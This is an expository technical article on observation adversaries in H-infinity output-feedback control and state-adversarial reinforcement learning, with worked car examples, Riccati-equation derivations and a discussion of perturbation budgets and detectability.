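# Adversaries that alter observations in output-feedback H-infinity control and state-adversarial reinforcement learning

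## Acting on measurements that an adversary can alter

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into actions on it, such as an autopilot or a neural network that drives a simulated robot. It receives only sensor readings, not the true condition of the system, so an opponent who can falsify the readings can make a good controller act badly without touching the system. Control theorists took up this problem around 1990 as part of H-infinity control, which designs for the worst disturbance instead of the typical one. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act from rewards, and the controller is called a policy. Researchers in that field gave a related problem a formal model in 2020.

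Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that uses its GPS location to plan a route to a goal. If the GPS reading is wrong, the car plans from the wrong location and can hit a wall. An observation adversary causes this kind of error by changing the policy's observations while leaving the true state as it was. A dynamics adversary acts on the system itself. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) train pendulum controllers against a dynamics adversary that moves the pendulum by applying a force, and the controller receives the pendulum's true position.

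A stripped-down car shows how much this difference matters. Let $x$ be the car's sideways distance from the middle of its lane, and suppose that steering sets the sideways speed $u$ directly. A crosswind adds $d$ to that speed, and a GPS error adds $e$ to the reading $y$:

$$\dot x = u + d, \qquad y = x + e.$$

The simplest sensible controller steers back in proportion to the reading, $u=-ky$, with some gain $k>0$. Under a steady crosswind the car settles at $x=d/k$, so a larger gain brings it as close to the middle as the designer likes. Under a steady GPS error it settles at $x=-e$ whatever the gain. The reading there is zero, so the measurements don't show that the car is a metre off. A controller that ignored the GPS ($k=0$) would be immune to $e$, but then even the lightest crosswind would carry the car off the road. The controller therefore has to use the readings to counter the wind,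 and this lets the observation adversary move the car.

### The control vocabulary, and a norm that becomes a game

The state $x$ is the list of numbers that, together with the future inputs, fixes how the system will move. The control $u$ is what the controller chooses, and the disturbance $w$ is everything that arrives from outside. The measured output $y$ is what the controller sees. The performance output $z$ collects whatever the designer wants to keep small, usually some tracking error and some control effort. Feedback means computing $u$ from measurements as they come in: state feedback if the controller sees $x$ exactly, output feedback if it sees only $y$. Bernhard (2015), in *Linear Quadratic Zero-Sum Two-Person Differential Games*, writes the linear case as

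$$\dot x = Ax+Bu+Dw,\qquad y=Cx+Ew,\qquad z=Hx+Gu.$$

The matrix $D$ carries the disturbance into the motion and $E$ carries it into the measurement. In the car, $w$ is the pair $(d,e)$. The single opponent in the standard H-infinity problem is therefore both a dynamics adversary and an observation adversary, and a pure observation adversary is the special case $D=0$. The problem was deliberately made this broad. In *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle et al., 1989), $w$ contains all external inputs, including sensor noise.

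Fix a controller and start the system at rest. Every disturbance then produces some performance output. The energy of a signal is the integral of its squared size over time, and the H-infinity norm of the controlled system is the largest ratio of output to disturbance, with both measured as square roots of energy:

$$\lVert T\rVert_\infty=\sup_{w\neq 0}\frac{\left(\int |z|^2dt\right)^{1/2}}{\left(\int |w|^2dt\right)^{1/2}}.$$

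For a linear system with constant matrices, this is also the largest amplification of a sine wave at any frequency. A design that keeps the ratio at or below a number $\gamma$ has attenuation level $\gamma$.

For the car with $z=x$ the norm works out to $\sqrt{1+1/k^2}$. That is about 1.41 for $k=1$ and 1.05 for $k=3$, and it never gets down to 1. The worst disturbance is a very slow one, in which crosswind and GPS error work together for a long time. (This $z$ leaves out steering effort. With effort included, a large gain would have its own cost, because rapid errors in the reading reach the steering multiplied by up to $k$.)

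The designer would like to find the controller with the smallest norm. Bernhard points out that the tractable problem is to decide whether some controller keeps the norm at or below a chosen number $\gamma$. The designer lowers $\gamma$ if such a controller exists and raises it if not, gradually approaching the best value. Doyle and colleagues use a similar search to compute the norm even for a fixed controller.

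The yes-or-no question turns into a game in a few lines. The norm is at most $\gamma$ when $\int|z|^2dt\le\gamma^2\int|w|^2dt$ for every $w$. Moving everything to one side gives

$$\int\left(|z|^2-\gamma^2|w|^2\right)dt\le 0\quad\text{for every } w,$$

and this holds for every $w$ exactly when it holds for the $w$ that makes the left side largest. So let an opponent choose $w$ to maximise the integral, and let the designer choose the controller to minimise it. One side's gain is the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum. The answer to the original question is yes if and only if the designer can hold the payoff to zero or less. (Strictly, Bernhard states this for the greatest lower bound over controllers, which no single controller need attain.)

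The opponent may use any disturbance, but the term $-\gamma^2|w|^2$ subtracts a penalty of $\gamma^2$ for each unit of its energy. In the car example with $\gamma=1.1$, the penalty is 1.21 per unit. With $k=1$, the opponent can hold $d=1$ and $e=-1$. The car then drifts to $x=2$, and the payoff grows by $4-1.21\times 2=1.58$ per unit of time. Because the system is linear, a disturbance ten times as large makes the payoff a hundred times as large, so the payoff has no upper limit. With $k=3$, the penalty for any disturbance exceeds what the disturbance adds to the payoff, so the opponent's best choice is to do nothing. Linear problems typically have one of these two outcomes. Rewriting the problem as a game does not require linearity, and *Robust H∞ Output Feedback Control for Nonlinear Systems* (James and Baras, 1995) applies the same game to nonlinear systems, with nature as the opponent.

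### The learning vocabulary

Reinforcement learning usually models the system in discrete time steps as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $p(s'|s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for that transition. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

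The return is the sum of the rewards along a run, with a reward $k$ steps ahead weighted by $\beta^k$. The discount factor $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1; at $\beta=0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it:

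$$V_\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\beta V_\pi(s')\right].$$

Control theorists minimise a cost and reinforcement learning researchers maximise a reward, so the adversary tries to raise the cost in control and lower the reward in learning. This difference in sign has no other consequences.

In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that training tunes to raise the return. Its input may be a short list of joint angles or all the pixels of a video game screen. Neural networks are prone to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly to change the output a lot. So people who deploy such policies worry about observation adversaries even when the permitted change is tiny.

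An observation adversary $\nu$ replaces the true state $s$ with $\nu(s)$ in the policy's input. In the Bellman equation, $\pi(a|s)$ becomes $\pi(a|\nu(s))$, but the transition probabilities and the reward still depend on $s$. Zhang and colleagues call this model a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP).

The partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an older model of imperfect sensing. In a POMDP, the policy sees a random observation whose probabilities are known for each true state, so it can use Bayes' rule to update a probability distribution over the possible states. Zhang and colleagues argue that those fixed probabilities cannot capture a worst case. Suppose the GPS error is one metre to the left or one metre to the right, with even odds at each reading. A policy can average many readings so that the errors mostly cancel. But an adversary limited to the same two errors can choose the left one every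 time, and then averaging does not reduce the error.

The adversary picks its rule knowing the policy, so the observation probabilities can change when the policy does. If the adversary always picked "left", the problem would be a POMDP in which "left" has probability one, and a designer who knew the rule in advance could subtract the metre. But once the designer subtracts the metre, "right" becomes the better attack, and the adversary switches to it.

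### Estimating the state and trusting the estimate

When the errors do follow known probabilities, a convenient method is to estimate the state from the measurements, then act as if the estimate were true. A problem has the certainty equivalence property if this method is optimal. Van de Water and Willems (1981), in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, credit the idea to Simon and Theil, and show that it must be stated carefully. One common version told the designer to replace every random quantity by its mean, but the result then depends on how the system is written. Suppose a random number $a$ is 1 or 9 with even odds, so that its mean is 5. A designer who writes the same system in terms of $b=\sqrt a$, which is 1 or 3 and has mean 2, will replace $a$ by $2^2=4$ instead of 5. Van de Water and Willems instead work out the best action for each way the uncertainty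 could turn out, and then average those actions given the measurements so far.

Under this definition they prove the property for the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, which has linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and normally distributed noise. The designer finds the best state-feedback law $u=-Fx$ as though the state $x$ were visible, and uses a Kalman filter to compute the expected state $\hat x$ from the measurements. The optimal controller is $u=-F\hat x$. $F$ does not depend on the size of the noise and the filter does not depend on the cost, so the two can be designed separately.

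Few problems let the designer reuse the full-information solution in this way. Bernhard (1996), in *A Separation Theorem for Expected Value and Feared Value Discrete Time Control*, gives a condition under which this is possible, notes that the linear-quadratic case meets it, and sees little hope of finding other instances under random noise.

The same work sets the random and adversarial cases side by side. In stochastic control a disturbance $w$ comes with a probability density $p(w)$, and the designer minimises a weighted average of the cost $J$. In minimax control $w$ comes with a penalty $c(w)$, which is zero for the most plausible disturbances and negative for the others, and the designer minimises what Bernhard calls the feared value:

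$$\mathbb{E}\,J=\int J(w)\,p(w)\,dw,\qquad \mathbb{F}\,J=\max_w\left[J(w)+c(w)\right].$$

Setting $c(w)=-\gamma^2|w|^2$ gives the H-infinity game. If $c$ is instead zero on a permitted set and minus infinity outside it, the adversary has a hard limit and is closer to the one in the SA-MDP. Neither game specifies probabilities, so the expected state is undefined in both. The minimax form of certainty equivalence replaces the LQG controller's $\hat x$ with a worst-case state.

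### How the two fields arrived here

H-infinity control began with George Zames's *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (1981), an early version of which he presented at a conference in October 1979. The optimal filtering methods of the time assumed one known disturbance spectrum, or one random process with known statistics. Zames was interested in cases where the designer knows only that the disturbance belongs to some set. In audio design, for instance, the disturbance may be a narrow-band signal anywhere between 20 and 20,000 hertz.

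Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, recalls that the chief motive for H-infinity control was stability when the model of the system is wrong. The same norm could express both model error and disturbance, and engineers accepted a worst-case treatment of noise, which might otherwise have seemed misguided, so that they could use one norm for everything. The theory does cover malicious sensor error, but because its founders were mostly worried about model error, I am somewhat cautious about reading H-infinity guarantees as security guarantees.

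A general solution to the H-infinity control problem existed by 1984, but it required solving a series of increasingly large Riccati equations (quadratic matrix equations) and tended to produce very complicated controllers. Keith Glover and John Doyle announced much simpler formulas in 1988. In their 1989 paper, Doyle and colleagues derived these formulas directly and reduced the output-feedback problem to two Riccati equations and a condition coupling them.

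Interpreting those equations as a game led to the minimax principle. Pierre Bernhard presented it in *A min-max certainty equivalence principle and its application to continuous time, sampled data and discrete time H∞ optimal control*, a 1990 report for INRIA, the French computer science institute. Tamer Başar and Bernhard's 1991 book, *H∞-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems*, builds the whole theory on dynamic games.

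Work on altered observations in deep reinforcement learning grew out of research on adversarial examples in image recognition. In 2017 several groups showed that small changes to the input could ruin trained policies. Zhang and colleagues describe these early attacks. Huang and co-workers altered the screens of Atari games, using the network's gradient to decide which way to shift each pixel. Kos and Song used the value function to guide the search for a damaging change. Lin and co-workers attacked at only some time steps and tried to lure the policy into a state the attacker chose. Behzadan and Munir showed that an attacker doesn't need the policy's network, because altered inputs that fool one network often fool another.

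The first defences used adversarial training, a method from image classification, by mixing altered observations into the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that in most environments this either made training unstable or did little against strong attacks. In 2020 they proposed the SA-MDP to try to define the problem such a defence should solve.

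## Deciding what the adversary may do to the observations

A controller that withstands one observation adversary can fail against another, so the designer has to describe the adversary before choosing a design method. The description specifies how large the errors in the observations may be and what the adversary knows when it picks them. It should also exclude errors that no real attacker or faulty sensor would produce.

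### A price on errors or a cap on them

The γ² penalty in H-infinity control applies to the energy of the errors but doesn't limit the size of any single error. In an SA-MDP, the adversary chooses each false observation from a perturbation set $B(s)$, usually all states within a distance ε (the budget) of the true state $s$, and incurs no penalty for any choice within the set. Zhang and colleagues restrict the adversary to this set because an unrestricted adversary can make the problem trivial.

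To see the difference, run the car from the previous section in discrete time steps without wind, and let it steer back by half its reading at each step:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\tfrac12\,(x_t+e_t).$$

The car starts in the middle of its lane. One attack adds a single GPS error of 1 metre, and the other adds an error of 0.1 metres at each of 100 steps.

| Attack | Error energy | Permitted at ε = 0.1 | Largest displacement | Sum of squared displacements |
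| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 m, once | 1 | no | 0.5 m | 0.33 |
| 0.1 m, 100 times | 1 | yes | 0.1 m | 0.99 |

The H-infinity adversary incurs a penalty of γ² for either attack. The SA-MDP adversary can't make the large error, but it can make the small one without penalty for any number of steps. By the energy measure, the small errors do three times as much damage as the large one. But if the edge of the road is 30 centimetres away, only the large error causes a crash, and an SA-MDP with ε = 0.1 excludes it.

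A guarantee of one kind only partly carries over to the other. Suppose a design has attenuation level γ, the system starts at rest, and no error exceeds ε. Over $T$ steps the error energy is then at most $\varepsilon^2T$, so the root-mean-square output is at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. This limits the average size of the output over the run but only weakly limits its peak. Conversely, a guarantee for errors up to ε = 0.1 does not cover an error of 0.11.

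Control theorists call a problem hard-constrained if it caps the adversary's alterations and soft-constrained if it penalizes them. To solve a hard-constrained problem, Iftar and Ozguner (1996) introduce an auxiliary soft-constrained one in *A game theoretic approach to the optimal control of uncertain systems*.

There are also mixed forms. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) sets one budget for the whole sequence of errors $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T$:

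$$\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\delta_t\rVert_p^p\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon.$$

With $p=2$, both attacks on the car use up a budget of 1. With $p=1$, the single error still uses 1 but the hundred small ones use 10, so the choice of $p$ determines how many small errors count as much as one large one. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ε-ball and adds a penalty inside it. The adversary draws false observations at random and is penalised for departing from the uniform distribution over the ball. It is therefore penalised for concentrating on the most harmful observations, but an error at the edge of the ball is penalised no more than one near the centre.

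### What the adversary knows, and who commits first

In both fields the adversary knows the controller φ and picks its best response, so the designer minimises the upper value of the game, $\inf_\varphi\sup_w J$. Many papers on attacks assume the adversary knows even more. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns generated images, the attacker also knows every deployed defence and reads the true state in real time. This assumption is cautious because a policy that withstands this attacker also withstands any less informed one with the same permitted errors.

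When the system and controller are deterministic, the H-infinity adversary is no weaker than one that reacts during the run, even though the supremum is over disturbance signals fixed in advance. Suppose a reacting adversary plays once against the known controller, and we record the disturbance it produces. If we restart the system from the same state and play the recording, the first measurements are the same, so the controls are the same, so the next state is the same, and so on to the end of the run. The recording therefore does as much damage as the reacting adversary did.

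This argument fails when transitions are random. Suppose a gust has pushed the car half a metre to the left or right with equal probability, and the adversary may shift the next reading by 0.1 metres. An adversary that sees the car can always choose the shift that leaves the car displaced by 0.3 metres after the next step. A fixed shift leaves it displaced by 0.3 metres half the time and 0.2 metres otherwise, which lowers the expected squared displacement from 0.09 to 0.065. Since transitions in an SA-MDP are usually random, its adversary has to be a function of the state.

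The controller needs to react to its measurements. For linear-quadratic games with exact measurements, Bernhard proves that the feedback law and a disturbance signal fixed in advance form a saddle point (neither side gains by changing its choice alone) exactly when the game's Riccati equation has a solution. If the controller must also fix its actions in advance, a saddle point requires a stricter condition.

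Limiting the adversary's information can make the design harder. Başar, in *Stochastic Differential Games and Intricacy of Information Structures*, studies games in which both sides see the state only through the same noisy sensor. The opponent there is a dynamics adversary. In a two-step example, it sees $y_0$ and chooses a push $v$, and the controller then sees $y_0$ and $y_1$ and chooses $u$:

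$$x_1=x_0+2v+w_0,\qquad x_2=x_1-u+w_1,\qquad J=\mathbb{E}\left[x_2^2+\lambda u^2-v^2\right].$$

Each $y_i$ is $x_i$ plus sensor noise. The starting state and all the noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. λ is the weight on control effort.

With exact measurements, the game has a saddle point for λ below 1/3, and above that the adversary can raise the cost without limit. The noisy sensor changes the controller but not this threshold. Certainty equivalence gives a saddle point only for λ below 3/25.

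At λ = 0.2, the certainty-equivalent controller predicts the push from $y_0$, relies on that prediction, and gives the later reading $y_1$ a weight of only 0.5. Each unit of $v^2$ then adds 1.2 to the cost but only 1 to the adversary's penalty, so the adversary always gains by pushing harder. The correct weight, about 0.57, reduces the 1.2 to exactly 1 and leaves the adversary indifferent to the size of its push. The adversary must in turn add random noise to its push, with a variance of about 0.17. Otherwise the controller could predict the push and would do better by returning to a weight of 0.5.

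Başar also finds that in the continuous-time game, each side has to run its own filter even though both read the same sensor, because a shared filter would need to know both sides' actions. A designer who assumes a poorly informed adversary therefore cannot simply replace the state with an estimate in the full-information controller, and may need a different controller.

### Choosing ε

A single ε for all state variables makes sense only if they have comparable scales, since an error of 0.1 may be large for a joint angle in radians and negligible for a speed. Zhang and colleagues therefore apply ε to normalised states in MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose robots are standard test cases. Normalising usually means subtracting a variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They set ε to 0.05 for the two-legged Walker2d, 0.075 for the one-legged Hopper and 1.5 for a simple arm called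 Reacher. For Atari games they use 1/255 of the pixel range, which is one level of brightness.

A choice of ε is easiest to defend when it is based on the sensor. If a car's position has a standard deviation of 10 metres in the training data and a spoofer can shift the GPS by 2 metres, ε for position is 0.2. Most papers use the ℓ∞ norm, which limits each variable separately, so a common ε of 0.2 would also let the adversary falsify the wheel speed by 0.2 standard deviations at the same time. Setting a different limit for each variable avoids this. In the H-infinity problem, the matrices $D$ and $E$ scale the effects of $w$. If a unit of $w$ produces either a gust of 1 metre per second or a GPS error of 2 metres, the adversary incurs the same penalty for both.

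Normalisation does not account for how much the policy relies on each variable. In *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) added a constant offset to one observed variable at a time for a Hopper policy trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy scored about 3,548 without an offset. An offset of 0.4 in the torso's angular velocity cut the score to 415, while the same offset in the torso's angle did not lower it.

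The effect of a given ε also depends on the policy. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, the strongest attack at ε = 0.20 reduced an ordinary PPO policy's discounted return of 421 by 399 points. It reduced the return of SA-PPO, a policy trained with Zhang and colleagues' method to keep its actions steady under observation errors, by fewer than 12 points from 349.

Chen and colleagues propose a method in which the user states how much discounted return the policy may lose, and an algorithm computes a separate budget for each variable in each state. The algorithm estimates locally how much a shift in each variable would worsen the chosen action, then makes the budgets as large as it can while keeping the predicted total loss within the tolerance. It also penalises large changes in the policy's actions, because these lead to states that the estimate does not cover. The loss under the worst of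 four attacks stayed within the tolerance in 77% of 48 tests. Some of the other losses were far above it. One Walker2d policy with a tolerance of 40 lost 128.

This method shows where a policy is fragile, but not whether it would withstand a particular attacker, because the method gives the adversary a smaller budget against a fragile policy.

### Errors that could pass for real readings

If the only limit is a cap of $\varepsilon$ on the error at each step, the adversary can reverse the error completely from one step to the next. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a wind that blows hard to the southeast and a moment later to the northwest. The paper adds a second cap, $\bar\varepsilon$, on how much the error may change per step, and usually sets it to $\varepsilon/5$. A second cap of $2\varepsilon$ or more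 has no effect, because two permitted errors can differ by at most $2\varepsilon$.

They argue that steady errors can be harder to resist than alternating ones. In the car example, a constant error of 0.1 metres moves the car 0.1 metres off centre, but an error that alternates between plus and minus 0.1 metres moves it only 0.033 metres. Still, the second cap only removes options, so the best coupled attack can't do more damage than the best uncoupled one. If a coupled attack does more damage in an experiment, the search for uncoupled attacks has failed to find the strongest one.

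Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, limit how detectable the attack can be to the victim. They cap the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions of the victim's observation and action sequences with and without the attack. If the divergence is zero, no statistical test on those sequences can detect the attack better than guessing.

Their smallest example has one step and two starting states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The victim sees the state, picks an action and earns 1 on average. An ordinary adversary always reports the wrong state, which reduces the return to 0 but makes the rarer state appear two-thirds of the time. The undetectable adversary misreports the rarer state every time and the more common one half the time, so the reported frequencies remain 1/3 and 2/3. The victim still earns 1/6 on average.

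For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues' perfect attack draws a false starting state and simulates the system from there, using the victim's actions. The victim therefore sees observations that follow the system's real dynamics but come from a simulated run rather than its own. A constant GPS offset has this effect on the car, because the readings change exactly as they would if the car had started somewhere else.

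The experiments used four simulated control tasks and a detector with a false alarm rate of 3%. The detector caught SA-MDP attacks almost every time but rarely caught attacks with a KL limit. Ten people watched videos of two of the tasks, and they also spotted the SA-MDP attacks and mostly missed those with a KL limit. The human study is too small to show that people can't detect such attacks. The automated test also somewhat favoured the attacker, because the researchers matched the KL limit to the detector's sensitivity in each task.

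Whether to restrict the adversary to attacks that escape detection depends on what the victim can do after an alarm. Franzmeyer and colleagues count a detected attack as harmless, which suits a robot that can stop safely but not an aircraft in flight. They argue for detection because robust policies alone help little against large errors. Randomised smoothing, a defence that adds noise to the observations, improved performance under attack by 61% at an attack budget of 0.05 but by only 15% at 0.2.

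### Limiting an attack by the return that remains achievable

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, set the budget by what a well-adapted policy could still earn. Let $Q$ be the best achievable return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. An attack preserves a fraction α of the reward if

$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a)\;\ge\;Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\left[Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right].$$

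If the best policy can earn 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst attack, α = 0.6 requires that a policy adapted to the attack can still earn 68.

The motivating example is a narrow bridge. On open ground, the agent can recover later even if the adversary hides nearly everything, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing impossible, however long the agent trains. Strong attacks near the bridge are useful if a detour exists, because the agent learns to take it. If the bridge is the only route, the attacks there must be weaker or the agent learns nothing.

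The best adapted policy is unknown during training, so Schott and colleagues use a slowly updated copy of the current policy in its place. A neural network estimates the return for different error sizes, and the adversary favours sizes that keep the required fraction of the return. On HalfCheetah, policies trained against one fixed error size did well at that size and poorly at others. Training with α = 0.6 gave better returns than training with fixed or uniformly random sizes, both at every test size and without an attack. The main comparison covers one robot and three training runs per setting.

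This limit is better suited to training than to modeling a real opponent, who has no reason to respect it. A designer who trains with it still needs a separate perturbation budget for testing.

### How a bad budget shows

Too large a budget lets the adversary remove the information from the observations. Two true states within 2ε of each other share at least one permitted false observation, so the adversary can make them look identical. If the edges of the car's lane are 1.5 metres either side of the middle and ε is 1.5 metres, the adversary can report "middle" at both edges, and the observation doesn't show which way to steer. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the ordinary optimal policy gets no reward under attack, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected and gets some. Training with such a budget can therefore reward a policy for ignoring its observations.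 A sign of this is that the policy's natural reward, its return without an attack, is about as low as that of a policy that receives no observations. In H-infinity control the failure is more obvious, because no controller meets the bound if γ², the penalty on the disturbance, is too small.

If the perturbation budget is too small, nearly every policy looks robust. In Chen and colleagues' Hopper tests at ε = 0.05, the worst attack reduced SA-PPO's discounted return by 0.6 points and another robustly trained policy's by 1.2. At ε = 0.20, the reductions were 28 and 152 points.

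## Designing a linear H-infinity controller for disturbed measurements

With the 1989 formulas of Doyle and colleagues, a designer can find out which attenuation levels are achievable for a linear system and write down a controller for each of them. The designer picks a level γ, solves two Riccati equations, checks an inequality that couples their solutions, and obtains a controller with as many state variables as the system. If any step fails, no controller achieves that γ. In Bernhard's notation, the system is again

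$$\dot x=Ax+Bu+Dw,\qquad y=Cx+Ew,\qquad z=Hx+Gu.$$

The car with a crosswind $d$ and a GPS error $e$ is small enough to solve by hand. Its output now includes the steering effort, so $A=0$ and every other gain is 1:

$$\dot x=u+d,\qquad y=x+e,\qquad z=(x,u).$$

With the effort included, the norm under the simple rule $u=-ky$ is at least $k$, which limits how hard the car should steer.

### What the design assumes

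The objective must penalize every nonzero control action, so $G$ is one-to-one and $R=G^{\mathsf T}G$ has an inverse. The disturbance $w$ must also be able to produce any combination of sensor errors, so $E$ is onto and $N=EE^{\mathsf T}$ has an inverse. This second condition rules out a perfect sensor and any combination of imperfect sensors whose errors always cancel.

The condition on $E$ is needed because the controller weights each reading by $N^{-1}$. Suppose a unit of $w$ produces a GPS error of η metres, so that $y=x+\eta e$. At γ = 2, the gain from the GPS reading to the controller's estimate is 1.7 for η = 1, about 10 for η = 0.1 and about 100 for η = 0.01. With a perfect sensor the gain would be infinite, and a controller that had to infer speed from position would have to differentiate the reading. Designers usually avoid this by assuming that a very accurate sensor has a small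 fictitious error. If the sensor might be attacked, the assumed error should reflect the error a spoofer can cause, which may be far larger than the sensor's ordinary noise.

The remaining conditions concern motions that don't die out by themselves. The control must be able to stop them and they must show up in the measurements, or no controller could stabilise the system. Doyle and colleagues also require that the disturbance can excite these motions and that they affect $z$, but only to simplify the theorems.

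Two further assumptions shorten the formulas. The disturbances on the motion and on the measurements are separate components of $w$ ($DE^{\mathsf T}=0$), and the cost has no cross term between state and control ($H^{\mathsf T}G=0$). *High Performance Computing of SDRE models with Discrete Kalman Filtering* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) explicitly divides $w$ into a process disturbance and sensor noise, and rescales the readings so that $N$ becomes the identity. Below, $M=DD^{\mathsf T}$ and $Q=H^{\mathsf T}H$.

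### The control Riccati equation

The control equation ignores the measurement problem and solves the game in which both sides see the state:

$$PA+A^{\mathsf T}P-P\left(BR^{-1}B^{\mathsf T}-\gamma^{-2}M\right)P+Q=0.$$

Its solution $P$ gives the value of that game, $x^{\mathsf T}Px$, which is the payoff from state $x$ onward if both sides play optimally. The term $BR^{-1}B^{\mathsf T}$ reflects how strongly the control can move the state for a given penalty, and $\gamma^{-2}M$ reflects the same for the adversary. Without the adversary's term, the equation reduces to the one for the ordinary linear-quadratic regulator.

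For the car it reduces to $P^2(1-1/\gamma^2)=1$, so

$$P=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-1/\gamma^2}}.$$

A solution exists for every level γ above 1, so a controller with access to the car's true position could achieve any such level. However, its steering gain $P$ grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

Doyle and colleagues use $P$ to turn the rest of the design into an estimation problem. Differentiating $x^{\mathsf T}Px$ along the motion, substituting the Riccati equation and completing the squares gives, for a run that starts and ends at $x=0$,

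$$\int\left(|z|^2-\gamma^2|w|^2\right)dt=\int\left(|u-u^*|_R^2-\gamma^2|w-w^*|^2\right)dt,$$

$$u^*=-R^{-1}B^{\mathsf T}Px,\qquad w^*=\gamma^{-2}D^{\mathsf T}Px.$$

Here $|v|_R^2$ means $v^{\mathsf T}Rv$. If the controller had access to $x$, it could set $u=u^*$, and the payoff could never be positive. Because it has access only to $y$, it has to estimate $u^*$, and the adversary can gain only from errors in that estimate. For the car, $w^*$ is a crosswind of $Px/\gamma^2$ with no GPS error, and this wind always pushes the car further in the direction it is already displaced.

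### The estimation Riccati equation

The estimation equation has the same form, with the measurements in place of the controls and the roles of $M$ and $Q$ exchanged:

$$A\Sigma+\Sigma A^{\mathsf T}-\Sigma\left(C^{\mathsf T}N^{-1}C-\gamma^{-2}Q\right)\Sigma+M=0.$$

Its solution $\Sigma$ measures how easily the adversary can move the system without the sensors showing it. If the adversary brings the state from rest to $x$ while every reading stays at zero, its penalty minus the cost that the displacement causes on the way is at least $\gamma^2x^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}x$.

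In the car, the adversary does this by pushing with the wind and setting $e=-x$, so that the GPS always reports the middle of the lane. A linear controller at rest then does nothing. The net penalty accumulates at the rate $\gamma^2(d^2+x^2)-x^2$. The push that minimizes the total is $d=x/\Sigma$, which makes the displacement grow exponentially, and the total is then $\gamma^2x^2/\Sigma$. Because the car's two equations are identical, $\Sigma$ equals $P$. At $\gamma=1.2$ both are 1.81, and the adversary's net penalty for hiding a displacement of one metre is 0.80.

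### The coupling condition

Once the car is off course, the adversary can stop hiding it. Even a controller that saw the exact state from then on would face a future payoff of $x^{\mathsf T}Px$. The adversary comes out ahead if this exceeds the net penalty for the hidden push. To prevent that, the design needs $x^{\mathsf T}Px<\gamma^2x^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}x$ for every nonzero $x$, which is the coupling condition:

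$$\text{largest eigenvalue of }\Sigma P<\gamma^2.$$

At γ = 1.2 the car fails this test even though both Riccati equations have solutions, because ΣP is 3.27, which exceeds γ² = 1.44. A hidden displacement of one metre gains the adversary 1.81 and incurs a penalty of 0.80. The net gain is 1.01, and the adversary can increase it without limit by scaling up the displacement. At γ = 2 the same displacement gains 1.15 and incurs a penalty of 3.46, so the adversary is worse off for hiding it.

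In general, the car has $\Sigma P=\gamma^2/(\gamma^2-1)$, which is below $\gamma^2$ exactly when $\gamma$ exceeds $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The smallest achievable level, $\gamma^*$, is therefore 1 with exact measurements and $\sqrt2$ with disturbed ones. If a unit of $w$ produces a GPS error of $\eta$ metres, the same calculation gives $\gamma^*=\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta=2$, $\gamma^*$ is about 2.24, so a designer who assumes a stronger spoofer can only offer a weaker guarantee.

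When $D=0$, the adversary can only alter observations. If the system is stable without control and starts at rest, the solution is Σ = 0 and the controller ignores its sensors. This does not hurt performance because no disturbance acts on the state. If the system is unstable, the controller has to use the sensors. For $\dot x=ax+u$ with $a>0$ and $y=x+e$, the coupling condition gives $\gamma^*=a+\sqrt{a^2+1}$. This rises from 1.62 at $a=0.5$ to 4.24 at $a=2$, so false readings can do more damage when the uncontrolled system diverges faster, even with the best linear controller.

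### The controller and its filter

If all the tests succeed, the controller is

$$\dot{\hat x}=A\hat x+Bu+\gamma^{-2}MP\hat x+\left(I-\gamma^{-2}\Sigma P\right)^{-1}\Sigma C^{\mathsf T}N^{-1}\left(y-C\hat x\right),$$

$$u=-R^{-1}B^{\mathsf T}P\hat x.$$

The control law is the state-feedback law with $\hat x$ in place of $x$. This $\hat x$ is the worst-case state, which minimax certainty equivalence justifies using here. For the car at γ = 2, $P=\Sigma=1.155$ and $\Sigma P=1.333$, so the controller is

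$$\dot{\hat x}=-2.598\,\hat x+1.732\,y,\qquad u=-1.155\,\hat x.$$

The ordinary LQG controller for the same car, which treats $d$ and $e$ as independent white noise, has $P=\Sigma=1$:

$$\dot{\hat x}=-2\hat x+y,\qquad u=-\hat x.$$

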